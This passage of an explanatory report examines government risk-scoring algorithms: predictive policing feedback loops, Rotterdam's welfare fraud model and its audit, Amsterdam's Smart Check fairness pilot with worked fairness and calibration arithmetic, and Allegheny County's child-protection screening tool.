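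Geolitica did not answer The Markup's questions or comment on its findings. It had earlier partly defended the software to the police in Elgin, Illinois, warning that it might not be very effective in places with little crime. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers as Geolitica was closing down in 2023, said only that it had not bought the prediction code.

Plainfield's stated reason for dropping the software was lack of use rather than its hit rate. Captain David Guarino told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," and said a summer mentoring scheme might have been a better use of the money. A retired sergeant quoted on the company's website had claimed to have trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes, but the records support Guarino's account. Officers visited about one box in 184, and the department said even those visits were coincidences.

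Elgin's experience suggests why officers might ignore such a tool. Its police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers questioned the method and believed their own experience led them to similar predictions. To find out whether the forecasts duplicate officers' judgment or add useful information, a department has to record its officers' choices beside the software's, as Los Angeles did with its analysts in the trial. When officers ignore the boxes, the department gets no benefit from the forecasts and cannot learn whether patrolling those areas would have helped.

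### Patrols that attract patrols

The most common objection to crime forecasting is that its predictions can reinforce themselves. If the software directs officers to a neighbourhood, they record offences there that would go unrecorded in a less patrolled area. Those records raise the neighbourhood's forecast, and the software directs officers there again.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that, in a simple model, crime records can draw nearly all patrols to one area even when another has almost as much crime. The model city has two areas and one officer. An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to the first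 area and 11 percent of visits to the second. A fair split, in proportion to these rates, would give the first area about 48 percent of patrols. But its share shrinks towards zero, because extra visits to the second area produce more records, which lead to more visits there.

The result depends on the urn recording only what the officer finds. Ensign and colleagues also modeled crimes that residents report themselves, wherever the officer is, and found that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. With the same crime rates, their formula gives the first area 38 percent of patrols if residents' reports carry a tenth of the weight in the data. If the reports carry half the weight, the area gets 46 percent, and the distortion is less than two percentage points.

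The strength of this feedback therefore depends heavily on the type of crime. The simulation that made the feedback argument famous, published by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in 2016, applied PredPol's algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. The software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true rate of drug use, because police find most drug offences themselves. But by 2019 Los Angeles was using PredPol only for car theft and for burglary and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about when the owner calls them. LASER was more exposed to feedback because its bulletins encouraged officers to seek out listed people, and each "quality" contact, which in practice meant an incident involving a gun, could add a point to the person's score.

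Brantingham and colleagues make the same distinction in their defence of PredPol. They also found that the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested during the Los Angeles trial did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but so did crime, and arrests per crime did not rise. This is useful evidence against a large immediate effect. It does not cover stops that ended without an arrest, and it cannot show whether the arrests were biased under both methods. The trial was also too short to rule out a feedback loop that builds up over years.

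Reports from the public have their own bias, because people in some areas call the police less often. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation based on Bogotá in which districts that reported a smaller share of their crimes received fewer predicted hot spots than they should have. In the simulation, this error left victims with too little protection, even though patrols had not influenced the data.

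Semsar and colleagues also asked whether ordinary crime maps avoid the loop. They ran PredPol's model and two versions of hot-spot mapping, which shows where past crimes cluster, through 300 simulated days in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. All three methods showed feedback. PredPol's model detected the most crime in seven of the eight cases and had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' shares of police in five. But in all eight, its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods over time, so its advantage might not last. The direction of the bias changed with the data. Records of aggravated assault drew the model's patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, while records of all crimes mostly drew them towards white ones. The simulation assumed that people everywhere report crime at the same rate and that patrols prevent none of it, so it can't predict what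 would happen in Baltimore itself.

None of these studies observed the feedback loop in a working police department. The loop also requires officers to follow the forecasts and stay long enough to record an offence. Plainfield's officers did not follow them, and most visits in Los Angeles lasted less than a minute. The objection is strongest for a department that uses the software heavily and feeds it drug arrests or other offences that officers find themselves.

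### A ban in Santa Cruz

Santa Cruz, California, began testing PredPol in 2011, the same year as Los Angeles. Its police chief suspended the software in 2017, and in June 2020 the city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing, the first such ban by an American city. The police departments in Los Angeles and Plainfield had only stopped using a product and could later choose another, while a Santa Cruz police chief who wanted to try again would have to ask the council first.

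## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, built the kind of system that the hypothetical county was considering. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by how likely they were to be receiving money they were not entitled to. Each year it sent the highest-scoring recipients, an average of 1,000 people, for investigation. Outsiders could examine this model more closely than any of the American police systems because the city gave the code and the finished model to journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains how they analyzed it.

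### From case files to a ranking

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model with the city, which took over development in 2018. The project team described its work in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report to the city government on "benefit fraud analytics". The team labelled a past investigation a hit if the city had then reclaimed money, ended the benefit or adjusted it, whether or not the person had committed fraud. It chose this broad label because the records did not always show whether a person had meant to deceive, so the model did not distinguish people who had misunderstood a form from people who had lied.

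The version in use in 2020 and 2021 had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an account of the same investigation written with WIRED, 54 of the inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as a person's ability to influence others. Written comments were entered into the model only as a 1 if the caseworker had written anything in the box and a 0 if the box was empty, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would be used to calculate a risk score.

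Rotterdam's model used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree sorted people by a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions and gave each person a value. The model added up the values from 500 trees and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because each answer determined the next question, the effect of an input depended on the person's other characteristics, and being male could raise one person's score and lower another's.

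An investigation could mean a check of bank statements and proof of address, or a home visit in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to cuts, large repayments or the end of the benefit. According to a minister's answers to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (2022), the city argued that it could not check every recipient within a year or two, that scoring spared low-risk recipients an unnecessary check, and that a member of staff always carried out the investigation.

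### What a lift of 1.5 is worth

Rotterdam tested the model against random selection before putting it into full use, a comparison that Chicago's police had refused to make. Between March and June 2017, investigators examined 151 people drawn from the 1,000 highest scorers and 101 drawn at random from all recipients, without knowing who belonged to which group. The project team compared the results with those of the city's earlier methods, some of which appear below. A hit means the city ended the benefit or reclaimed money.

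| How the city chose people | Investigated | Benefit ended | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's high scorers, 2017 | 151 | 22.5% | 40.4% |
| At random, 2017 | 101 | 8.9% | 30.7% |
| At random, earlier sample | 771 | 12.6% | 24.3% |
| Men living alone | 3,957 | 18.8% | 27.2% |
| Men living in someone else's home | 2,401 | 23.5% | 25.8% |

The gap in hit rates between the two pilot groups was not statistically significant. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still have appeared about one time in eight. A gap at least as large as the one in ended benefits would have appeared less than one time in a hundred (*p* < 0.01).

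The table is weaker evidence that the model beat the existing process. The model's hit rate was well above the 26 or 27 percent that investigators had achieved with simple profiles such as "men living alone". But random selection also did better than those profiles in 2017, so something other than the model had raised hit rates that year. The team suspected a change in how investigators worked, or the large number of people in the pilot who shared living costs. Measured by benefits ended, selecting men who lived in someone else's home did as well as the model.

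In a separate internal evaluation, which Lighthouse Reports obtained, the city found the model 50 percent better than random selection, a lift of 1.5. Suppose 20 percent of households on welfare have an error in their benefit, and the city investigates 1,000 households. Random selection would find 200 errors. The model would find 300, and the other 700 households would be investigated even though their benefit was correct. If the city's older profiles would have found 250 errors, the model would add 50.

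These numbers are invented, but the base rate is realistic, since the city found errors in about 21 percent of randomly selected recipients. When 20 percent of recipients have errors, even a perfect model has a lift of only 5, so Rotterdam's 1.5 is not as far behind Plainfield's robbery and assault forecasts as it looks. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's error rates for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That slightly overstates the problem, since the model found 50 percent more errors than random selection would, but 100 extra errors per 1,000 investigations is a small gain for a system that used 315 facts about each person.

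The financial case also turned out to be weaker than expected. The project team had estimated savings of about €2 million a year if the city carried out 3,000 investigations from the top of the list, but the city carried out only about a third of that number.

The pilot had also revealed other problems. Everyone in the high-scoring group already had an entry in the city's fraud records, even if only because of a tip, compared with 31 percent of the random group. The project team warned that the model could keep sending investigators back to the same people, a loop that critics of crime forecasting also describe. High scorers also seemed more likely to have left welfare for a job or a course before anyone could investigate them (8 percent, against 3 percent of the random group). The team guessed that frequent contact with the city precedes both good and bad exits from welfare, and that the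 model had learned only about the bad ones.

### Copies that differ in one trait

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the material. The city refused to release the data used to fit the model and sent charts of it instead, but the code behind the charts contained the records, without names. They covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated.

The journalists first compared how often the model flagged different groups in these records, counting the top 10 percent of scores as flagged. This comparison cannot show which trait is responsible. If the model flags more women than men, the reason could be their sex or that the women in the data are younger. To isolate the effect of sex, the journalists scored two copies of the records that were identical except that everyone was listed as male in one and female in the other.

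About 11 percent of people in the female copy scored above the threshold, compared with 9 percent in the male copy, so being a woman made a person 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. The gap in average scores was smaller in the real records because other differences between men and women partly offset it.

In the real records, parents were over-represented among flagged people by a factor of almost 1.7. But when the journalists changed the records to give everyone one child, the share flagged rose to only 1.09 times the normal 10 percent. Most of the gap came from other traits common among parents, such as a past relationship, so deleting the question about children would probably have left much of it in place.

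Language, the subject of about 20 inputs, had a larger effect. Setting all the measures of Dutch proficiency to "poor" rather than "good" made the model 2.2 times as likely to flag someone. The effects of different traits also compounded. The model flagged more than five times as many people in a copy of the data where everyone was a migrant mother as in one where everyone was a single Dutch man.

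Lighthouse Reports could not show that these differences were mistakes. The city withheld the outcome of each investigation, so the journalists did not know whether women, parents or people with poor Dutch had more errors in their benefits. If these groups did, even an accurate model would flag them more often. This is quite plausible for people with poor Dutch, because recipients must report small changes in their household and finances through a process that many do not understand. The experiment also created some improbable people, such as someone over 60 with a small child, and it tested only the last version of the model. A second run on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

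The finding about age does not depend on the missing outcomes. Age had by far the most influence on the score, and being young raised it. Yet the records included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The city had also chosen many people in the records because of tips or checks on particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood, so even those 52 may not have been typical.

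Outcome data also would not have settled whether the city should use language at all. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that using language to select people as high-risk is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. In the answers to parliament, the minister wrote that a government can justify distinctions on grounds such as ethnicity or sex only in exceptional cases. The aim must be legitimate, the method must be suitable and proportionate, and there must be no less intrusive alternative. The model's accuracy matters to that test because it is hard to call a method proportionate when it doubles some people's chance of investigation and finds few errors that simpler methods would miss.

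### The audit, and a check that nobody ran

The city could have found much of this itself. Its code included a script to test whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth of scores. The handbook for the city's data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said staff had run similar tests and found some groups over-represented. In response, the city changed the model's inputs four times but kept using it. In 2021 Richard Moti, the member of the city's executive responsible for welfare, still insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

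On 15 April 2021 the city's independent Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) published its review of Rotterdam's algorithms, which it summarises in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). It found that the city had no complete inventory of its algorithms, so it could not tell which ones needed safeguards, and that no one had overall responsibility for them. The city also had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not check whether they outperformed older methods. The 2017 pilot was a partial exception, but the project team had said that its numbers were too small to prove an advantage over the older profiles.

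The auditors singled out the welfare model. They could not trace how staff had made its ethical choices, and residents called in for re-examination could not see what part the model had played. The auditors also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for a characteristic the model does not use directly, such as ethnicity. They found that the city had done too little to prevent biased results.

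The city's executive accepted all six of the Court's recommendations. Four days after publication, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten asked the council to go further. Their letter, *Brief FNV en Platform over Gekleurde Technologie* (2021), called for a halt to risk profiling until it was clear whether, and how, the city could do it lawfully.

### From pause to abandonment

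The city suspended the model later that year, though accounts differ on when. Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities, reports that it did so immediately, while Lighthouse Reports gives mid-2021 and the Pulitzer Center late 2021. The city said it suspended the model because its own tests had found bias that it could not remove. Unlike in Chicago, there is no sign that a lack of money played a part. The tests alone do not explain the timing, because the city had known for some time that the model over-selected certain groups. The audit had made public a technical problem that staff were already handling.

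At first the city planned to replace the model. In 2023 it told Lighthouse Reports that it was working on a version with "maximum transparency, easy to explain and without any appearance of bias", while acknowledging that no such model could be completely free of bias. Amsterdam was trying something similar with its own model, Smart Check.

Whether any such model could be acceptable was the subject of advice that the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit published in November 2023, without a commission from the city. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, set out the conclusions of a committee of experts and interested parties. The committee held that cities may use profiling to choose people for re-examination, but only under strict conditions. It wanted cities to combine profiling with random samples, so that they do not see only what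 they already expect, and to treat re-examination more as help with getting a claim right than as a search for suspects. It went through Rotterdam's inputs one by one:

- Acceptable: age, missed appointments, reminders to supply information, taking part in a work programme, and type of household.
- Unacceptable: sex, postcode, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist, assertiveness and professional appearance.

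The committee also judged methods such as Rotterdam's too complex for a city to explain to the people it selects. Switching to an explainable method would have sacrificed little accuracy, because Rotterdam's model had a lift of only 1.5. The list of inputs classes age as acceptable, although age was the input for which Rotterdam's records were most clearly inadequate, so the list offers less protection than it seems to. The committee noted the unrepresentative data but left data quality out of its advice, reasoning that existing guidance already covered it.

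The replacement apparently never went into service. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (2025) that Rotterdam gave up algorithmic risk scoring in 2023, after the Lighthouse Reports investigation and an internal inquiry. They also write that the model was used only until 2021. Both dates make sense if the city stopped using the old model in 2021 and dropped the plan for a new one in 2023.

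The Court of Audit's criticism had a longer-lasting effect on how the city manages its other algorithms. By July 2021 the city planned to hire an algorithm expert and set up an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021), and the council adopted a first set of rules in 2022. The Court's second report, *Kleur bekennen* ("showing one's colours"), which the council had requested, was published in 2024 and was milder. According to Gemeente.nu, the Court identified more than 60 potentially risky algorithms, some of them very advanced, while that September the city's public register listed 20, only 8 of them as high-risk. The Court called internal supervision weak and found that the city had not yet kept its promise to involve residents in developing algorithms.

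The Court's main objection in 2021 was that nobody was in charge. By 2024 it was that officials were deciding questions the Court thought politicians should settle, such as which risks to residents are worth taking. In October 2024 the responsible alderman proposed that councillors hold a guided session to decide which values should govern the city's algorithms and which should take priority (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Afdoeningsvoorstel toezegging wethouder Struijvenberg over Rapport Rekenkamer Rotterdam kleur bekennen*, 2024). A year later Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) proposed revised rules, citing the Court's report as one of the reasons.

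## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam began designing a welfare model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) in 2019, while Rotterdam was still using its own. The city wanted the model to be fair and understandable, and it let outsiders examine it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city immediately provided the code and documents that the newsroom requested in January 2023. Ten months later, after a pilot on live applications, the city stopped the project.

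Smart Check scored people applying for welfare, unlike Rotterdam's model, which scored people already receiving it. Normally an Amsterdam caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. City figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) show that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to do the first screening instead, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

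### Fifteen inputs and a threshold

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using "investigation-worthy" as the label. The model had 15 inputs, including whether the applicant had received benefits before, the value of their assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcode that can stand in for ethnicity. If an application scored above 0.56, the model flagged it for further investigation.

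Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model developed at Microsoft Research. This type of model calculates a separate contribution for each input and for some pairs of inputs, then adds them up, so staff can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised or lowered the score. In Rotterdam's model, by contrast, the effect of one answer depended on many others. A model with this simpler structure can be as accurate as a more complex one. In Microsoft Research's own test on income data, the explainable model scored 0.928 and a boosted-tree model 0.927, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

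Being able to explain a score does not make the label behind it correct, however. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. It took several other precautions:

- It assessed the model's likely effects on privacy and human rights.
- It tested the model for bias and ran the same test on its caseworkers' choices, which few governments do.
- It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved the project.
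- It described the model in a public register before the pilot.
- It trained staff not to trust the model too much.

According to the Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide whether to pay the benefit.

### The Participation Council says no

In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare and work. The group was still not persuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it.

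Goelzer's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account of the project on the research site Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the group's objections. The group considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a few irregularities, and objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

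According to the letter, around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Other figures support this, since caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of people and fewer than half of investigations found a problem, which means the city found problems in at most 3.5 percent of cases. When fraud is this rare, most flags are likely to be wrong whether they come from a caseworker or a model, so the argument also counted against the city's existing investigations. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the group, accepted this. When asked about discrimination in the existing process, she told reporters that the group had always said it was there.

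The city responded by removing age and some other inputs, then continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole group would ever have backed the idea. The complaint about democratic control proved justified, because the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot, and nobody asked it to vote.

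### Four measures of fairness

The city had to define "fair" before it could test for it. According to results published by Lighthouse Reports, the first model flagged 53.04 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58 percent of Dutch applicants. It wrongly flagged 17.68 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 percent of all Dutch applicants, meaning that their applications did not warrant an investigation. Four common measures of fairness use these figures in different ways.

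| Measure | What it compares between groups | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 17.68 ÷ 53.04 = 33.3% | 13.70 ÷ 34.58 = 39.6% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of people not worth investigating | 17.68 ÷ 40.3 = 43.9% | 13.70 ÷ 53.0 = 25.9% |

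The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants had a higher false discovery rate, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The measures disagree because the groups had different base rates. The last row of the table implies that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. (Both figures are far above the 7 percent that caseworkers flagged in practice, so the data did not resemble the normal flow of applications.) As in the county example, let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the model flags and *f* the false positive rate. Let *d* be the false discovery rate. Then for any model and any group,

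*f* = *s* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × *d*/(1 − *d*).

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits this relationship to a 2017 paper by Chouldechova. Even if a model found half of the true cases in each group, and a third of its flags were wrong in each group, the formula with Amsterdam's base rates gives a false positive rate of 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 22 percent for Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would face a much higher risk of investigation because more of the other applicants in their group had errors. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) identifies only two exceptions, when the groups have the same base rate or when the model separates true cases from the rest perfectly.

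Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. The city reasoned that an unfounded investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that metric too narrowly tied to the model's efficiency.

This is a reasonable choice when a wrong flag can lead to a home visit, but it protects innocent applicants less than it seems to. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, the city would call it fair. With the base rates above, it would still have flagged 37 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating and 28 percent of the Dutch ones. Comparing false positive rates would reveal that gap, but that measure is disputed too, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using it as a test of fairness at all.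 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that the right measure depends on what follows a flag. Equal false positive rates matter most when the result is detention, while for a test that only triggers a second look, it may matter more that the system misses an equal share of true cases in each group. Smart Check is between the two, since its second look could be intrusive.

All four measures are also vulnerable to label bias. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, that would explain part of the difference in base rates, and none of the measures would detect it.

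### Changing the weight of past cases

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The caseworkers' errors, by contrast, led to more unfounded investigations of women and Dutch nationals.

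The model did not use nationality, so the city could not fix the problem by removing that input. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), published the same month, warns that other inputs can act as proxies. The analysts then used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training.

Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 have the label "investigation-worthy", and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 have it. The analysts could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups have the equivalent of 50. Among people without the label, they would count each Western case as 0.83 and each non-Western case as 1.25. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the reweighted data, so inputs that are useful only as proxies for nationality help the model less. These numbers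 are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in the same directions.

Reweighting made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationalities almost equal on the earlier applications, and the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag parents than other applicants, and that gap also grew substantially. The city had corrected only for nationality, and it later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

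The formula only rules out closing all the gaps while base rates differ and the model still makes mistakes. A more accurate model, or one that drops a badly chosen input, can narrow several of them at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares reducing bias to whack-a-mole, in which a reduction by one definition always means an increase by another.

The city had earlier reasons to be cautious about technical corrections. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch national statistics office (CBS), describes a study that the researcher Goedhart completed at the city in October 2020. Goedhart concluded that formulas for making algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises" and that much depends on the quality of the original data. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results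 for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes.

### The 2023 pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, but the applications the model flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. The bias had also reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Nobody has established why. The weights may have suited the old cases but overcorrected when applied to different applicants, and some of the gap could be due to chance in a pilot of this size.

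The account on Openresearch.amsterdam is much more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so the less favourable version is more credible. But European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent them the totals. The tests did not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results, although Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

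The sources also disagree about what caseworkers did during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model "fully replaced" the old screening, which left the city with nothing to compare it with. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications at the same time. The register entry, written before the pilot, may explain the difference. Under the process it describes, an employee would check each application the model flagged, and other staff could refer applications it had passed. But an employee who already knows the model's answer is not choosing independently. For a fair comparison, caseworkers would have had to screen the same applications without seeing the scores, much as analysts and the algorithm in Los Angeles chose boxes separately.

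### What a score of 0.56 meant

Much of the increase in investigations probably came from the threshold. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 56 percent of people with a score of 0.56 are true cases. A model calibrated on data where half the cases are true will give scores that are far too high where true cases are rare.

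The correction uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not.

1. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27.
2. If half of the training cases were true, the odds for a typical training case were 1. At 7 percent, the odds for a typical applicant are 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or 0.075.
3. The odds in practice were therefore 13 times lower. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives 0.096, which is a probability of about 9 percent.

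So someone just above the threshold had roughly a 9 percent chance of being a true case. People with higher scores had a higher chance, so this does not mean that 91 percent of flags were wrong. A score would have had to be about 0.94 to mean a 56 percent chance in practice.

The 9 percent figure assumes that exactly half of the training cases were true. If 55 percent were, it falls to about 7 percent. It also assumes that caseworkers flagged the right number of people. Using the Participation Council's figure of 3 percent instead of the caseworkers' 7 lowers the result to about 4 percent. Finally, it assumes that the scores were calibrated on the training data, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that such models are often overconfident, and reweighting may have distorted the scores further.

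The most doubtful assumption is what *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift, in which true cases become rarer but true and false cases each look the same as before. In Amsterdam, the training cases were people the city had already chosen to investigate, and those it cleared had probably looked more suspicious than an ordinary applicant with nothing wrong. If ordinary applicants rarely scored as high as 0.56, an applicant at the threshold actually had more than a 9 percent chance of being a true case.

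Lighthouse Reports considers the threshold easy to fix, since the city could have raised it to reduce the number of investigations. A higher threshold would not have improved how the model ranked applications, and it might not have removed the new bias. But the pilot compared a model that flagged many people with caseworkers who flagged few, and flags usually become less reliable further down a ranking. With a higher threshold, the model might have beaten the caseworkers at the same number of investigations, but the pilot's results don't show whether it would have.

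### Back to the caseworkers

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city had required that Smart Check not discriminate unintentionally, and he could not be certain that it met this condition. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended stopping, arguing that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure was growing. The council accepted the decision on 17 April 2024.

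The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The first figure is rough because existing staff in several teams did the work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

One view is that the pilot served its purpose, because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, found that it did not work as promised and stopped before it affected more. De Koning and others on the team disagreed and wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping also meant choosing to return to screening by caseworkers, who had biases of their own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had systematically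 tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

Berkers's objection is serious because, in the city's own test, caseworkers had been more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals without cause, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Several weeks before Groot Wassink's announcement, the city's executive replied to the regional court of audit in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). The executive agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms, and called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary.

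The city could not be certain that caseworkers don't discriminate either, so the model's performance was a better reason for stopping. The city had built Smart Check to investigate fewer people and choose them more accurately, and by Lighthouse Reports' figures it did neither. If the more favourable account is right and the model outperformed caseworkers, the case for another trial with a higher threshold was stronger than the alderman acknowledged.

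In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent caseworkers' bias in handling applications, because everyone has biases, but that a second employee checks every decision. He also announced a pilot that would add random checks to those that staff make when something looks suspicious, in the hope of seeing whether bias plays a part. The city had separately promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

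## Child-protection screening: three systems dropped and one kept

Amsterdam stopped its pilot and went back to screening by caseworkers, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool gives risk scores to reports of child neglect to help staff decide which ones to investigate, and the county relies on staff to overrule it when they disagree. Los Angeles County, the London borough of Hackney and the state of Oregon tried related tools and stopped.

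### From a phone call to a score

When a teacher, relative or neighbour calls to report a worry about a child, a call screener takes down the details, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Wrongly setting a report aside can leave a child in danger, while an unnecessary investigation brings an official into a family's home and can begin a process that ends in court.

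Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate other reports, which mostly allege neglect, such as inadequate housing or a parent's drug use. The tool is meant to influence only these other reports, which made up 85 percent of the Allegheny reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

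Before 2016, screeners had access to the county's linked records but little guidance on how to use them. In a summary of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) writes that screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and set aside one in four of the highest-risk ones. If those risk levels came from the model's own scores, the figures show how often screeners disagreed with the model, but they don't prove that the screeners were wrong.

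A university team in New Zealand led by Rhema Vaithianathan built the model under contract to the county. The team started from nearly 77,000 past reports and 800 recorded facts. The model uses data on everyone named in a report, including parents, other children in the home and the alleged perpetrator. Its inputs cover earlier reports, courts, jail, other county services and the child's birth record, but do not include race.

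Allegheny County's screening tool predicts whether a court will order a child removed from home within two years. On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Removal and harm are different, because some children who suffer harm stay at home and some removals may be mistakes. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

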